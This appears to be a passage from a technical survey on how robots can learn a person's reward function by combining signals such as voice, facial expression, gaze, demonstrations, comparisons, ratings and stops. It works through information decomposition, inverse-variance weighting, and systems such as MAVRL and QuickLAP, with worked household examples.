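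In 2010, Williams and Beer defined redundancy by taking the amount of information each channel provides about each possible answer, keeping the smaller amount for each answer, and averaging these. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) objected that this does not fully capture redundancy, because two channels can provide the same amount of information without providing the same information. Suppose the robot has to learn two unrelated things, whether to favour speed or care and whether to start with the glasses or the plates. The voice reveals only the first, and gaze only the second. The two channels have no information in common, yet the 2010 formula gives 1 bit of redundancy.

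Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions*, brought the decomposition into machine learning with a different definition, devised by Bertschinger and colleagues. Imagine that a researcher records people's voices on Monday and their faces on Tuesday, and knows their preferences on both days. The recordings show how each channel relates to the preference, but not which tones go with which expressions. The definition considers every way of pairing them that fits both sets of recordings, and picks the one that would be least informative. Synergy is the difference between this and the information in the real pair:

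S = I_p(X₁, X₂; Y) − min I_q(X₁, X₂; Y)

Here p is the real joint distribution, and the minimum is over all distributions q that match p on each channel separately. Synergy is then the information a researcher could lose by never recording the channels at the same time. In the example with the glasses and plates, this definition gives each channel 1 bit of unique information and no redundancy, which seems right.

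It can't be extended to more than two channels on Williams and Beer's scheme without some of the parts becoming negative, as Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues showed in *Reconsidering unique information* (2014). This is a problem for a robot with four channels, for which the scheme has 166 parts. Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches and find no consensus. Researchers may not reach one even with more time, because some of the properties that people want from a definition contradict each other. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) adds further proofs of such contradictions. A figure for synergy therefore means little unless the definition behind it is also given. The gain from adding a channel, U₂ + S, is safer to quote because it is the difference between two ordinary mutual informations and is the same under any definition that obeys the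 three equations.

### Averaging noisy channels

Often two channels measure the same thing, each with some error. Suppose the robot wants to know how much its owner minds when two glasses touch, on a scale from 0 to 10. The voice gives an estimate x₁ and the face an estimate x₂. Both are right on average, and their errors are independent, with variances σ₁² = 1 and σ₂² = 4. (The variance is the average squared error of an estimate that is right on average.) If the robot gives the voice a weight w and the face the rest, its combined estimate is

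w x₁ + (1 − w) x₂

and the variance of this estimate is

w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂².

This is smallest where its derivative with respect to w is zero, so that wσ₁² = (1 − w)σ₂². Solving for w gives

w = σ₂² / (σ₁² + σ₂²) = (1/σ₁²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²).

This rule is called *inverse-variance weighting* because each channel's weight is proportional to one over its variance. In the example, the voice gets a weight of 4/5 = 0.8 and the face gets 0.2. The combined variance is 0.64 × 1 + 0.04 × 4 = 0.8, a modest improvement on the 1.0 of the voice alone. With equal weights, the variance would be 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 4 = 1.25, so a robot that averaged the two channels would do worse than one that used only the voice.

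*Visual-haptic integration with pliers and tongs* cites a 2002 experiment by Ernst and Banks which suggests that people weigh sight and touch in much this way when they look at an object while handling it. Four people judged the height of a raised bar by sight, by touch and by both. When the picture was clear, the smallest difference they could reliably see was about half the smallest they could feel. That makes the variance for sight about a quarter of that for touch, close to the ratio in the example. As Ernst and Banks added noise to the picture, people relied more on touch, and their judgments with both senses were about as precise as the rule predicted.

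Later experiments broadly agree, though not always exactly. *Humans optimally integrate cutaneous and proprioceptive cues in haptic size perception* (Allen and Goldreich, 2026) extended the finding to two cues within touch, the curve of a disk against the fingertips and the distance between the fingers. In *Multisensory integration in virtual interactions with distant objects* (Kirsch and Kunde, 2019), people enclosed shapes on a screen with hand-controlled cursors, and the results went in the direction the rule predicts but differed systematically from the predicted magnitude. All these experiments concern physical sizes, which researchers can set or measure, so they can check a channel's variance more directly than they could for preferences.

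When two channels like these are equally noisy, neither has unique information under Liang and colleagues' definition, and the whole improvement from combining them counts as synergy. Redundancy can't account for the improvement, because in the decomposition it means information that one channel would have provided anyway. Engineers tend to use the word differently, calling such channels redundant because they measure the same quantity.

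### When the errors are shared

The weights above assume that the two readings have independent errors. The readings themselves should rise and fall together, since both reflect how much the owner minds. That assumption fails when their errors also rise and fall together, as when a headache makes the owner both sound and look more annoyed about the glasses than the owner really is.

Suppose a system averages n equally noisy channels, each with variance σ², and the errors of every pair have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the sum contains n terms of σ², one for each channel, and n(n − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each ordered pair. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

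σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

With σ² = 1 and three channels, the variance is 0.33 if the errors are independent and 0.67 if their correlation is 0.5. Each further channel helps less, and the variance approaches ρσ² as n grows, so at a correlation of 0.5 even a thousand channels can't do better than two independent ones. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) measures the loss by the number of independent sources that would be as good as a given set of dependent ones. By this measure, the three correlated channels are equivalent to 1.5 independent ones.

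Correlation also changes the best weights. If the voice and face have variances of 1 and 4, as before, but their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight for the face is zero. At a correlation of 0.8, its best weight is −1/3, and the combined variance comes back down to 0.8. The weight is negative because the face shares the voice's error and exaggerates it. If the face shows much more annoyance than the voice, both readings are probably too high, and the robot should lower its estimate. A robot could only use this if it knew the correlation fairly accurately, which would take many recordings of both channels together.

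The same problem affects beliefs about which of two preferences someone has. Suppose the robot starts with even odds on whether its owner values speed or care. The owner's tone is three times as probable if the owner values care, and the facial expression is twice as probable. If the two signals are independent given the preference, the robot can multiply these ratios to get odds of 6 to 1 in favour of care, a probability of 0.86. But the expression may come only from raising the voice in that way, which moves the same facial muscles in any speaker. Multiplying the ratios would then count the same evidence twice. The odds should stay at 3 to 1, a probability of 0.75, because the expression adds nothing once the robot has heard the tone.

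The correct calculation asks how probable the expression is given the tone as well as the preference:

odds after = odds before × P(tone | care)/P(tone | speed) × P(face | tone, care)/P(face | tone, speed)

The last ratio is 1 for an echo. Systems such as *MAVRL* (2026) that use a separate likelihood for each kind of feedback leave out this dependence on the other signals.

An error as small as 0.11 grows quickly with repetition. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second records a one-second frown 30 times. If the robot treated each picture as fresh evidence at 2 to 1, the frown would produce odds of about a billion to one.

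### Two mugs

Combining channels can also reveal a preference that is invisible in each of them. Suppose somebody is looking at two mugs, A and B, and prefers one of them. The robot can see which mug the person is looking at and whether the face shows liking or disliking. Assume that the person looks at each mug half the time whichever they prefer, that they show liking when they look at the preferred mug, and that they show dislike when they look at the other one. There are four equally likely cases:

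| Looking at | Face shows | Preferred mug |
|---|---|---|
| A | Liking | A |
| A | Dislike | B |
| B | Liking | B |
| B | Dislike | A |

A robot that sees only the person's gaze learns nothing about which mug they prefer. When the person looks at A, they prefer A in one case and B in the other, so the probability that they prefer A stays at one half. A robot that sees only the face also learns nothing, because a person who smiles may be smiling at either mug. The two channels together carry 1 bit about the preferred mug, and all of it is synergy because each channel alone carries 0 bits. This structure is the logical operation "exclusive or", which Williams and Beer use as their standard example of synergy. The taxi experiment by Cui and colleagues had a similar structure, with the game record in place of gaze.

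If the robot didn't know which glance went with which expression, the odds would stay even after a thousand hours of gaze recordings and a thousand hours of facial recordings. Multiplying the separate likelihoods also fails, for the same reason that it double-counted the echo. The person is equally likely to look at A under both preferences, so the look has a likelihood ratio of 1. The frown does too, so their product is 1. The calculation works only if the robot uses the probability of a frown *while the person is looking at A*, which is 0 if they prefer A and 1 if they prefer B.

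Real gaze isn't perfectly even. In the image-choice experiment by Papadopoulos and colleagues, people spent about 52 per cent of their looking time on the picture they chose. If the same proportion held for the preferred mug, observing where somebody looked at one random moment would give about a thousandth of a bit of information about which mug they preferred.

The other assumptions matter too. Somebody who dislikes both mugs will frown at A without preferring B. A measurement error in only one channel reverses the conclusion. If the robot identifies the mug correctly 90 per cent of the time and the expression 80 per cent of the time, with independent mistakes, it gets the preference right 74 per cent of the time (when both readings are right or both are wrong). The information it gains about the preference falls from one bit to 0.17 bits. If the webcam can't distinguish two neighbouring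 mugs, the robot learns nothing about which one the person prefers, however well it reads the face.

Infants begin to connect gaze and expression with action at around one year old. In *Infants' ability to connect gaze and emotional expression to intentional action*, Phillips, Wellman and Spelke (2002) showed babies an adult who looked with delight at one of two toy cats. A screen closed, then reopened to show her holding one of the cats. Babies tend to look longer at events they don't expect, and the 12-month-olds' looking times differed depending on whether she held the cat she had admired or the other one. The 8-month-olds' did not. The task resembles the mug problem but leaves out its harder half, because the adult was always pleased and a baby could have predicted the outcome from her gaze alone. Phillips and colleagues point out that they didn't test the cues separately. A full test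 would include an adult who looked at one cat with disgust and then picked up the other.

### How much synergy is there in real recordings?

Liang and colleagues estimated synergy, redundancy and unique information for several collections of recordings. In MUStARD, a set of clips for detecting sarcasm, synergy was 0.30 bits, redundancy was 0.14 and the unique information in each channel was only 0.01. This fits the idea that sarcasm is often a clash between the words and the way somebody says them. In MOSEI, a sentiment dataset, language alone supplied 0.49 bits and synergy only 0.04. A system could therefore judge sentiment fairly well from a transcript, but would need to compare the channels to detect sarcasm.

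Yadavalli and colleagues found that audio alone was far more informative than a transcript, which seems to conflict with the result for sarcasm. But a recording of speech contains both the words and the tone, so some of the information they measured in the audio could come from a mismatch between them.

A third dataset, closer to everyday behaviour, came from the phones of 17 adolescents who reported their mood every morning. Liang and colleagues compared the words the participants typed with the timing of their keystrokes, which is roughly a typed counterpart of prosody. They estimated 0.40 bits of synergy, 0.12 of redundancy and 0.04 of unique information. However, mood isn't preference, and with only 17 people, the figures could be quite different in another group.

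The exact amounts are also doubtful. Liang and colleagues tested their two methods on artificial data built to contain 0.56 bits of pure synergy. The methods estimated only 0.14 and 0.15 bits of synergy, along with 0.07 and 0.11 bits of redundancy that wasn't there. Synergy was still the largest part in both estimates, so the ranking of the parts is probably more reliable than their sizes.

As a check on the real recordings, the researchers asked three people to rate 50 examples from each of several datasets. *Multimodal Fusion Interactions* (2023) defines such ratings in plain terms, with synergy being how much a prediction changes when both channels are available. On sarcasm, the raters gave about as much credit to language alone as to synergy, and their agreement on these two ratings was no better than chance. Even people seem to find it hard to say whether the sarcasm was already in the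 words.

Learning systems also miss synergy most often. Liang and colleagues trained ten types of model and estimated that they captured, on average, 0.41 bits of redundancy, 0.37 of unique information and 0.21 of synergy. Models that added up separate predictions from each channel captured 0.09 bits of synergy, compared with 0.33 for a design that multiplies the features of one channel by those of the other. Contrastive training, which rewards a network for finding what matching signals have in common, can also lose synergy.

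Designers can make the same mistake when choosing sensors. If they test each channel alone and drop those that predict nothing, they will discard both the camera and the eye tracker in the mug problem. Liang and colleagues found that, among channels with almost no unique information, removing one tended to do more damage the more synergy their trained model had captured, with a correlation of 0.73.

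### What more channels cannot repair

Inverse-variance weighting assumes that every channel is right on average. If all of them are wrong by the same amount b, averaging leaves that error untouched, and the expected squared error becomes

b² + σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

Suppose a taxi is waiting outside, so every channel overstates the owner's usual dislike of slow work by 1 point. If the channels also have independent random errors of variance 1, the expected squared error is 2 for one channel, 1.33 for three and still slightly more than 1 for a thousand. A robot that didn't know about the taxi would leave out the squared bias, b², and estimate its expected squared error with a thousand channels at 0.001. Comparing the channels wouldn't reveal the bias, because they all share it. If only the voice were off, its disagreement with the face and gaze would give the robot a reason to doubt its estimate.

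Extra channels also don't help when none of them depends on the preference in question. If the owner puts out only cheap tumblers, their voice, face, gaze and handling of the glasses may be unrelated to how they would want the robot to treat an heirloom, in which case the robot learns nothing about heirlooms from them. The signals must be unrelated to that preference even when taken together, since, as the mugs show, a channel that carries no information alone may still help in combination. If they are, the robot could ask its owner or wait for an evening when the heirlooms are on the table, but another sensor at the same dinner would make no difference.

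## How can different signals count as evidence about one reward?

A robot can keep one set of beliefs about its owner's reward function and update them with Bayes' rule, using a separate observation model for each kind of signal. This lets it combine a comparison, a demonstration and a shout without first converting them into the same kind of data. The hard part is writing the observation models, and researchers have mostly started with signals that people give on purpose.

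### Signals as choices

Jeon and colleagues propose a general recipe called *reward-rational choice*. It treats a signal as an option c* that the person picked from a set C of options they could have picked. A reward function scores only the robot's behaviour, so the recipe also needs a *grounding function* ψ, which translates each option into behaviour. The sentence "Do not go over the water", for instance, has no reward of its own, but ψ can map it to the routes that stay dry. The Boltzmann rule then becomes

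P(c* | r, C) = exp(β × r(ψ(c*))) / Σ exp(β × r(ψ(c)))

where the sum runs over every option c in C. If an option can lead to several outcomes, the rule uses their average reward.

The three ways of clearing the glasses from the table can serve as an example. Suppose that an owner who values speed would give up 20 minutes to avoid a chipped glass, and that an owner who values care would give up 100. The average costs, in minutes, are then as follows:

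| Way of carrying the glasses | Time | Risk of a chip | Cost if the owner values speed | Cost if the owner values care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All in one armful | 2 | 10% | 4 | 12 |
| Two at a time | 5 | 2% | 5.4 | 7 |
| One at a time | 8 | 0% | 8 | 8 |

Let the reward be minus the cost, and let β be 0.5. In a comparison, the robot shows the owner two options, so it knows the choice set exactly. If it offers the armful and the single trips, an owner who values speed picks the single trips with probability 0.12, and one who values care picks them with probability 0.88. Picking the single trips therefore favours care over speed by odds of 7.4 to 1.

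In a demonstration, the options are everything the owner could have done. If these are the three in the table, an owner who values speed makes single trips with probability 0.08 and one who values care does so with probability 0.36, which gives odds of 4.3 to 1. The evidence is weaker than in the comparison because an owner who values care would more often have carried two at a time.

Nobody shows the owner these options, and Jeon and colleagues warn that the robot may assume the wrong set. Suppose the owner has a sore wrist and can manage only one glass at a time. The set then has only one option, which has probability 1 under both rewards, so the demonstration isn't evidence for either. A robot that didn't know about the wrist would still infer odds of 4.3 to 1 in favour of care.

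The owner can choose how to carry the glasses but not whether one chips. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) therefore treats a demonstration as a series of choices, one for each action. The probability of each action depends on the total reward expected after it.

The recipe also covers behaviour that doesn't look like a choice between trajectories. When the owner switches the robot off, they could have left it alone instead. Jeon and colleagues ground "off" in what the robot has done so far followed by standing still, and "leave it alone" in the rest of its plan. If the owner presses the button as a stack of plates tilts, that is evidence that they prefer a half-cleared table to what would happen if the robot continued.

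### What would a frown be a choice between?

Jeon and colleagues list ten kinds of feedback, including physical corrections, sentences and the state in which people leave a room, but not facial expressions or tone of voice. The obvious choice set for a face would be a smile, a frown and a neutral expression, but how to ground them is less clear because all three would be reactions to the same behaviour.

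Ratings raise the same difficulty. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) grounds every rating of a trajectory in that trajectory, so a score of one and a score of five have the same reward. Applied unchanged, the rule above would make both scores equally probable, so something else has to link the score to the reward.

For praise and punishment, Jeon and colleagues avoid this problem by using the person's expectations. They ground "good" in what the robot did and "bad" in what the person expected it to do, so a "no" means that the expected behaviour would have been better. Suppose the owner expected the robot to carry two glasses at a time, but it carried them all at once. With the costs in the table, a "no" favours care by 2.8 to 1. If the owner expected single trips, it favours care by 7.4 to 1. The robot therefore has to know what the owner expected, which it can't observe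 either.

This model suits a deliberate "no" better than a frown. When the robot does what the owner expected, the two options have the same reward, so the model gives a "no" a probability of one half. Most faces stay still most of the time, so a model that predicted a frown in half of all uneventful moments would misread almost everybody. Changing β doesn't help, because it has no effect when the rewards are equal. Some people frown rarely, and only when something is wrong, so a model of the face needs one number for how often a person frowns when the rewards are equal and another for how much a difference in reward changes this.

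The formula may still be useful for involuntary signals, because a choice rule can predict behaviour that nobody chose if its probabilities match what people do. But before we collect any data, we have some reason to expect a match for a deliberate answer and hardly any for a frown.

### From two kinds of feedback to several

Combined reward learning began with deliberate signals, mostly demonstrations and comparisons. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) use both in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features the designer has listed, such as speed or distance from an obstacle, so the robot only has to learn the weights. The demonstrations, which have their own β, set the robot's starting belief about the weights. The robot then shows the person two or more trajectories at a time and asks which is best, and each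 answer narrows that belief.

Demonstrations and choices between trajectories make up for each other's weaknesses. A demonstration covers a whole task, but robot arms are hard to steer, and Bıyık and colleagues cite evidence that people want a self-driving car to drive more timidly than they do. Choosing between two trajectories is easier, but each choice provides at most one bit of information. Bıyık and colleagues prove that, in their framework, the robot learns most by taking the demonstrations first, because it can then ask about what they left uncertain.

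The robot also has to ask questions that the person can answer. A robot that only tries to halve the range of possible speeds might ask whether someone would rather merge into traffic at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour. Bıyık and colleagues choose questions that should be informative to the robot and easy for the person, and the robot stops asking when the next answer would be worth less than the trouble of giving it. They report that, in simulations and two user studies with a robot arm, their method learned rewards more efficiently than either source alone.

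*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) adds corrections, in which a person pushes the robot's arm onto a better path. If the reward's features are known, the robot can multiply the likelihoods of the three kinds of feedback. But a factory robot that has no feature for the angle of a chair leg can't learn to keep the leg upright. Mehta and Losey therefore use a neural network that learns the reward directly from the robot's states. They train it to score whatever the person did higher than slightly altered versions of the same movement, which stand in for the options the person turned down.

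### How MAVRL works

*MAVRL* objects that such methods add up separate training penalties for each kind of feedback, so the designer's choices determine how much each kind counts. Its alternative is to approximate a single posterior:

P(R | D) ∝ P(R) × P(D₁ | R) × P(D₂ | R) × P(D₃ | R) × P(D₄ | R)

Here R is the reward function, and D₁ to D₄ are a person's comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops. The product assumes that the kinds of feedback are independent given the reward.

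Calculating this posterior exactly would mean considering every possible reward function, so MAVRL trains a network, the *reward encoder*, to approximate it. The encoder takes a state and an action and returns a mean and a variance for the reward of that step. Its input doesn't include the kind of feedback the step came from. A second network estimates Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after an action, because the likelihoods for demonstrations and stops depend on it.

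Each kind of feedback then has its own likelihood. For comparisons, MAVRL uses the Boltzmann rule with the total rewards of the two trajectories. For demonstrations, it applies the rule to each action in turn, using Q-values.

For ratings, the model supposes that the person has a rough impression of the total reward, R(ξ) for a trajectory ξ, and reports the category it falls into. If category k lies between the cutpoints ψₖ₋₁ and ψₖ, the probability of choosing it is

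P(rating = k) = F(ψₖ − R(ξ)) − F(ψₖ₋₁ − R(ξ))

where F is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. (These cutpoints are unrelated to the grounding function ψ.) They need not be evenly spaced, so the step from three to four stars can be larger than the step from four to five. A score of one and a score of five now have different probabilities even though both describe the same trajectory.

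For stops, the model adds up how much the robot has fallen short. The shortfall Δ of an action is its advantage under the best policy with the sign reversed. If the person has not yet intervened, the probability that they do so at step τ is

h(τ) = 1 − exp(−λ × Σ ρ^(τ−t) × Δₜ)

where the sum runs over all steps t up to τ. A larger λ describes a less forgiving person, and a ρ below 1 makes older mistakes count for less.

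Training repeats the same few operations. The program takes a batch of each kind of feedback, and the encoder gives a mean and a variance for every step in it. The program draws a random reward for each step from these, then calculates how probable the feedback would be under the rewards it has drawn. Finally it adjusts the networks to increase a single objective:

sum of the average log-likelihoods − λ_KL × D_KL + λ_TD × L_TD

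The log-likelihoods favour rewards that explain the feedback. D_KL measures how far the encoder's output is from the prior, a bell curve around zero, so subtracting it discourages extreme or overconfident estimates that the feedback doesn't support. L_TD keeps the two networks consistent with each other. It is high when the reward of each step agrees with Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, a′), which is how much the expected total changes from that step to the next.

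MAVRL is only partly right to claim that nobody now has to decide by hand how much a demonstration should count against a rating. Someone still has to set or estimate β, and a higher β for comparisons makes each one count for more. The objective as printed also averages over each kind of feedback, whereas Bayes' rule would sum, so a single demonstration can have as much influence as 64 comparisons combined.

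### What MAVRL found

The researchers ran the tests in six simulated environments. Three were grid worlds, and the others were standard control problems: swinging up a jointed pendulum (Acrobot), balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole) and landing a spacecraft (LunarLander). For each set of feedback, they learned a reward, trained an agent to pursue it and scored the agent by the true reward. They scaled the scores so that random behaviour gets 0 and an agent trained on the true reward gets 100.

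| Environment | Best single kind | All four kinds | Best single kind, equal budget | All four kinds, equal budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 84.1 (stops) | 100.0 | 61.6 | 61.9 |
| Grid with sparse rewards | 95.0 (demonstrations) | 100.0 | 70.0 | 52.9 |
| Grid with a trap | 78.3 (comparisons) | 95.3 | 74.5 | 46.3 |
| Acrobot | 99.7 (demonstrations) | 97.9 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| CartPole | 100.0 (ratings) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
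| LunarLander | 115.7 (demonstrations) | 93.5 | 115.7 | 112.4 |

In the main experiment, the full combination was best or nearly best in four environments. The exceptions were Acrobot, where the scores were nearly equal, and LunarLander, where demonstrations alone did much better. (Scores could exceed 100 because the agent trained on the true reward wasn't perfect.) The kinds of feedback also provided different information. On the grids, demonstrations made the reward fairly certain along the expert's path but gave little information about it elsewhere, ratings identified the goal, and stops marked the places to avoid.

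But the combination also had more feedback to learn from. On the grids, it used 64 comparisons, 64 ratings, 256 stops and one demonstration, while each type of feedback alone had only its own share. In the equal-budget test, every condition received a total of 256 items for LunarLander and 64 elsewhere, and the combination's advantage on the grids disappeared. On the grid with a trap, comparisons alone scored 74.5 and the four-way mixture scored 46.3. The difference on the sparse grid is less certain because both scores have standard errors above 10 points.

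Choosing the right pair of feedback types worked better than using all of them. On the cliff grid, demonstrations and ratings together scored 99.1 with the same 64 items. For a household robot, this suggests that another kind of feedback is worth having if it comes on top of what the robot already gets, as a frown would, but may not be if it replaces the owner's answers to useful questions. The budget counts a demonstration and a comparison as one item each, although a demonstration would usually take a person much longer.

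Learning one reward jointly did better than learning four separately and averaging them, which scored only 54.9 on the cliff grid. A reward learned from one kind of feedback has an arbitrary scale, so averaging several can combine numbers in different units. The jointly learned reward was also the closest to the true reward on two grids and the second closest on the third, by a measure that ignores differences of scale and the harmless changes Φ can introduce, though it was still some way from an exact match.

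Computer programs generated all of this feedback, and none of it was vocal, facial or gaze data. The programs used the same kinds of formula that MAVRL assumes, and in the main experiment MAVRL had the correct noise settings. In a separate experiment with corrupted feedback, the demonstrations were the mixture's weak point. The researchers tuned the training by checking how well the resulting agents did on the true reward, which would not be available for a robot in someone's kitchen. In the equal-budget test, they tuned the split between kinds of feedback the same way.

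### Words and corrections from real people

Two other systems use signals that people give more naturally. One of them, *QuickLAP*, by Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, combines a push on the controls with whatever the person says at the same time. A driver who steers away from a traffic cone also moves out of the lane and perhaps towards a puddle, so the movement alone doesn't show which of these the driver wanted. If the driver also says "Stay away from the cones", the goal is clear, but not how far away to stay.

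The reward is again a weighted sum of listed features. When somebody intervenes, one call to a language model picks out the features that the words refer to. Another proposes a change µ in the weight of each feature, along with a confidence in that change. The system turns low confidence into a high variance σ². It also measures ΔΦ, the amount by which the push changed the feature. The weight then changes by

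(σ² × ΔΦ + µ) / (Λ × σ² + 1)

where Λ measures how firmly the system holds to its present weight. Λ is high for features that the words don't mention, so those hardly change.

Suppose the feature is the distance between glasses, the push changes it by 0.5, the words suggest a change of 2, and Λ is 1. If the owner says "keep the glasses apart" and σ² is 0.1, the weight rises by 1.86, close to the 2 that the words suggest. If the owner says "careful!" and σ² is 10, the weight rises by only 0.64, close to the 0.5 that the push alone would give. This is inverse-variance weighting again, applied separately to each feature.

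The push may have too much influence, because the language model receives ΔΦ before it proposes µ, and the formula then adds ΔΦ too. If µ partly repeats the push, the system counts that part twice. However, Abi Nader and colleagues found that the language model did worse without this context, because it couldn't connect vague words to anything on the road.

In simulation, nearly all of the accuracy came from the words. On a road with a cone and a puddle, the error in the learned weights was 0.59 with corrections alone and 0.08 with corrections and words together. In the most complex road scene, a version that used only the language model's proposals was as accurate as the full system (errors of 0.20 and 0.21). The two were also about equally accurate with a simulated robot arm.

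The result was different in the main study with real people, where 15 non-experts taught a simulated car with a steering wheel and their voices, using three versions of the system in varying order. The error was 0.58 with corrections alone, 0.57 with the language proposals alone and 0.46 with both, and the combination was significantly better than either. People often said things like "move to the right lane", which didn't correspond to any feature, so the system had to rely more on the wheel. One participant said "stay away" while steering towards the obstacle. Another said "coin" instead of "cone", but the language model still interpreted this correctly because there was a cone on the road.

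This is good evidence that a system can learn more from two natural channels than from one. But the improvement over corrections alone was about a fifth, compared with more than four fifths in the simulated scene with the puddle. Participants found the combined system easier to understand than the one that used only corrections, but not significantly easier to use. They were teaching a driving style that the researchers had shown them, so the study measured how well people can convey a given preference. Their own preferences may be harder to put into words. Although the participants spoke aloud, the system worked from a transcript, which discards the tone of voice.

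### Speech and gestures as advice

Trick, Herbert and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Bayesian Fusion of Multimodal Advice*, combine channels one step earlier. Their system works out which action a person is recommending, and the researchers program the reward themselves. One classifier listens for keywords and another watches arm gestures, and each gives a probability for every action. The system multiplies these and rescales the products to add up to one:

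P(action | speech, gesture) ∝ P(action | speech) × P(action | gesture)

Multiplying the classifiers' probabilities assumes that their errors are independent and that all actions are equally likely beforehand. If there are two possible actions and both classifiers give the same one 80 per cent, the normalised product gives it 94 per cent. Averaging, which some earlier systems used, would leave it at 80 per cent.

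Ten people used the system to teach a robot arm to make pancake batter by pouring milk and flour into a bowl. The researchers deliberately put a flower next to the flour on the shelf, so that the two were hard to tell apart from either speech or pointing. Participants gave advice for the first 20 rounds, and then the robot practised without them.

The robot learned faster with the combined advice than without advice for all ten participants. For six of them, it also learned faster than with an older rule by Cruz and colleagues, which follows the more confident classifier when the two disagree, and for the other four the rules performed about equally. The new system chooses actions at random in proportion to their combined probabilities, which helps when the more confident classifier is wrong. Suppose speech gives flour 55 per cent and flower 45, while the gesture gives them 40 and 60. The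 older rule would pick the flower, but the new system would pick the flour 45 per cent of the time.

The experiment shows that one way of combining speech and gestures is better than another. Because nobody tested speech or gestures alone, it doesn't show that combining them is better than using just one. Participants could also use only set keywords and gestures, so their advice was closer to pressing buttons than to ordinary conversation.

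Advice like this could still become evidence about an unknown reward. For each candidate reward, the robot would calculate how probable it is that the owner would recommend each action, multiply this by the probability of the sounds and gestures given that action, and add up the results:

P(speech, gesture | r) = Σ P(speech, gesture | action) × P(action | r)

The sum allows for the robot mishearing, so an unclear word changes the robot's beliefs about the reward less than a clear one does.

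### Adding a tone of voice or a face

None of these systems includes tone or facial expression, though both Abi Nader and colleagues and Trick and colleagues name faces and gaze as possible extensions. The mathematics leaves room for them, since each new channel needs only its own likelihood. A simple one for loudness would be

x = b × A(s, a) + noise

where x is how much louder than usual the person is speaking, in standard deviations, and A(s, a) is the advantage of the robot's last action, calculated separately for each candidate reward. The number b, which differs between speakers, says how strongly the voice follows the advantage. It would be negative for someone who gets louder when things go badly.

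Suppose the robot gathers all the glasses at once, which has an advantage of −1 if the owner values care and +1 if the owner values speed. Let b be −0.3 and the noise have a standard deviation of 1. If the owner speaks one standard deviation louder than usual, the odds in favour of care are only 1.8 to 1. Even that assumes a slightly closer relation between loudness and advantage than Knierim and colleagues found for any of their teachers. For a speaker with a b of +0.3, the same loudness would favour speed by 1.8 to 1.

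The intensity grades for action units are ordered categories, like ratings, so MAVRL's rating formula could be adapted to them, with b × A(s, a) in place of the total reward. The cutpoints would also solve the problem of the still face, because the lowest cutpoint would be high for a person who seldom lowers their brows, so a grade of 0 would be normal for them. The formula for stops might suit a sudden cry, since the probability of a cry at each moment could rise with the robot's recent mistakes.

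A designer could also reuse a trained network like the one in EMPATHIC, but its output needs a correction. Such a network estimates the probability of an event given the face, while an observation model needs the probability of the face given the event. Bayes' rule converts one into the other by dividing by how common each event was in the training data:

P(face | event) ∝ P(event | face) / P(event)

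If the network assigns a 50 per cent probability to a crash based on a face, and half the events in its training data were crashes, the face gives the robot no evidence about whether there was a crash.

All these models have parameters that researchers must estimate from recordings in which they know what the person wanted. For deliberate feedback, Ghosal and colleagues do this by giving people a known reward to pursue and measuring how closely they follow it, using four rewards with five responses to each. In simulated grid worlds, this was enough to learn almost as well as with the true β. When the feedback was very noisy, it worked much better than the usual default of β = 1.

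The same method wouldn't work for frowns, because telling people to care about a glass won't make them frown sincerely when it chips. The researchers would have to give people a real reason to care, as Cui and colleagues did with money. The recordings would also need to include uneventful moments, to show how each person looks and sounds when nothing is wrong.

More recordings would probably be needed too. If the advantage and the noise both have a standard deviation of about 1, the standard error of b after n utterances is roughly 1/√n. Distinguishing a b of −0.3 from zero by two standard errors takes about 45 utterances, and a b of −0.15 takes about 180. Because people differ even in the sign of b, much of this data would have to come from the owner.

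If the right β for a signal is uncertain, it is safer to assume that the signal is weak. Ghosal and colleagues show that when a person makes a mistake, the likelihood of their true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. In the comparison between the armful and the single trips, raising β from 0.5 to 1 increases the odds from 7.4:1 to 55:1, so an owner who pressed the wrong button would mislead the robot much more. Underestimating β did much less harm in their tests.

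A shared reward could also reduce the need for special recordings, because the robot can use the owner's deliberate feedback to calibrate their involuntary feedback. If the robot has already learned from the owner's choices that they value care, it can measure how their voice changes when two glasses touch and estimate b from that. It couldn't start from the voice alone, because the sign of b is as ambiguous there as the sign of β is in demonstrations. So the robot might begin with b close to zero, learn mainly from comparisons and demonstrations, and give the voice more weight as it learns how this owner sounds when displeased.

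## How is a shared feature space for voice, face, gaze and action trained?

MAVRL combines several kinds of feedback by assuming they all depend on a common reward, but somebody has to write a formula for how each kind depends on it, and nobody yet knows the right formula for frowns and glances. A designer can instead train neural networks to turn each channel into a list of numbers, a *feature vector*, so that a system can combine or compare vectors from different channels. The networks can learn from unlabelled recordings that a certain tone of voice tends to accompany a certain expression. The system then needs explicit feedback only to learn which of the recorded moments are good and which are bad.

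### Joint and coordinated representations

Baltrušaitis, Ahuja and Morency (2017), in *Multimodal Machine Learning*, distinguish two ways of building such features. A *joint representation* is one vector computed from all the channels together:

z = f(x_voice, x_face, x_gaze, x_action)

The simplest version joins the measurements from every channel into one list. More often, each channel first passes through a few network layers of its own, and further layers combine the results. A *coordinated representation* keeps a separate vector for each channel, such as z_voice = f(x_voice) and z_face = g(x_face). During training, a constraint links these vectors, usually by requiring those from the same moment to be similar.

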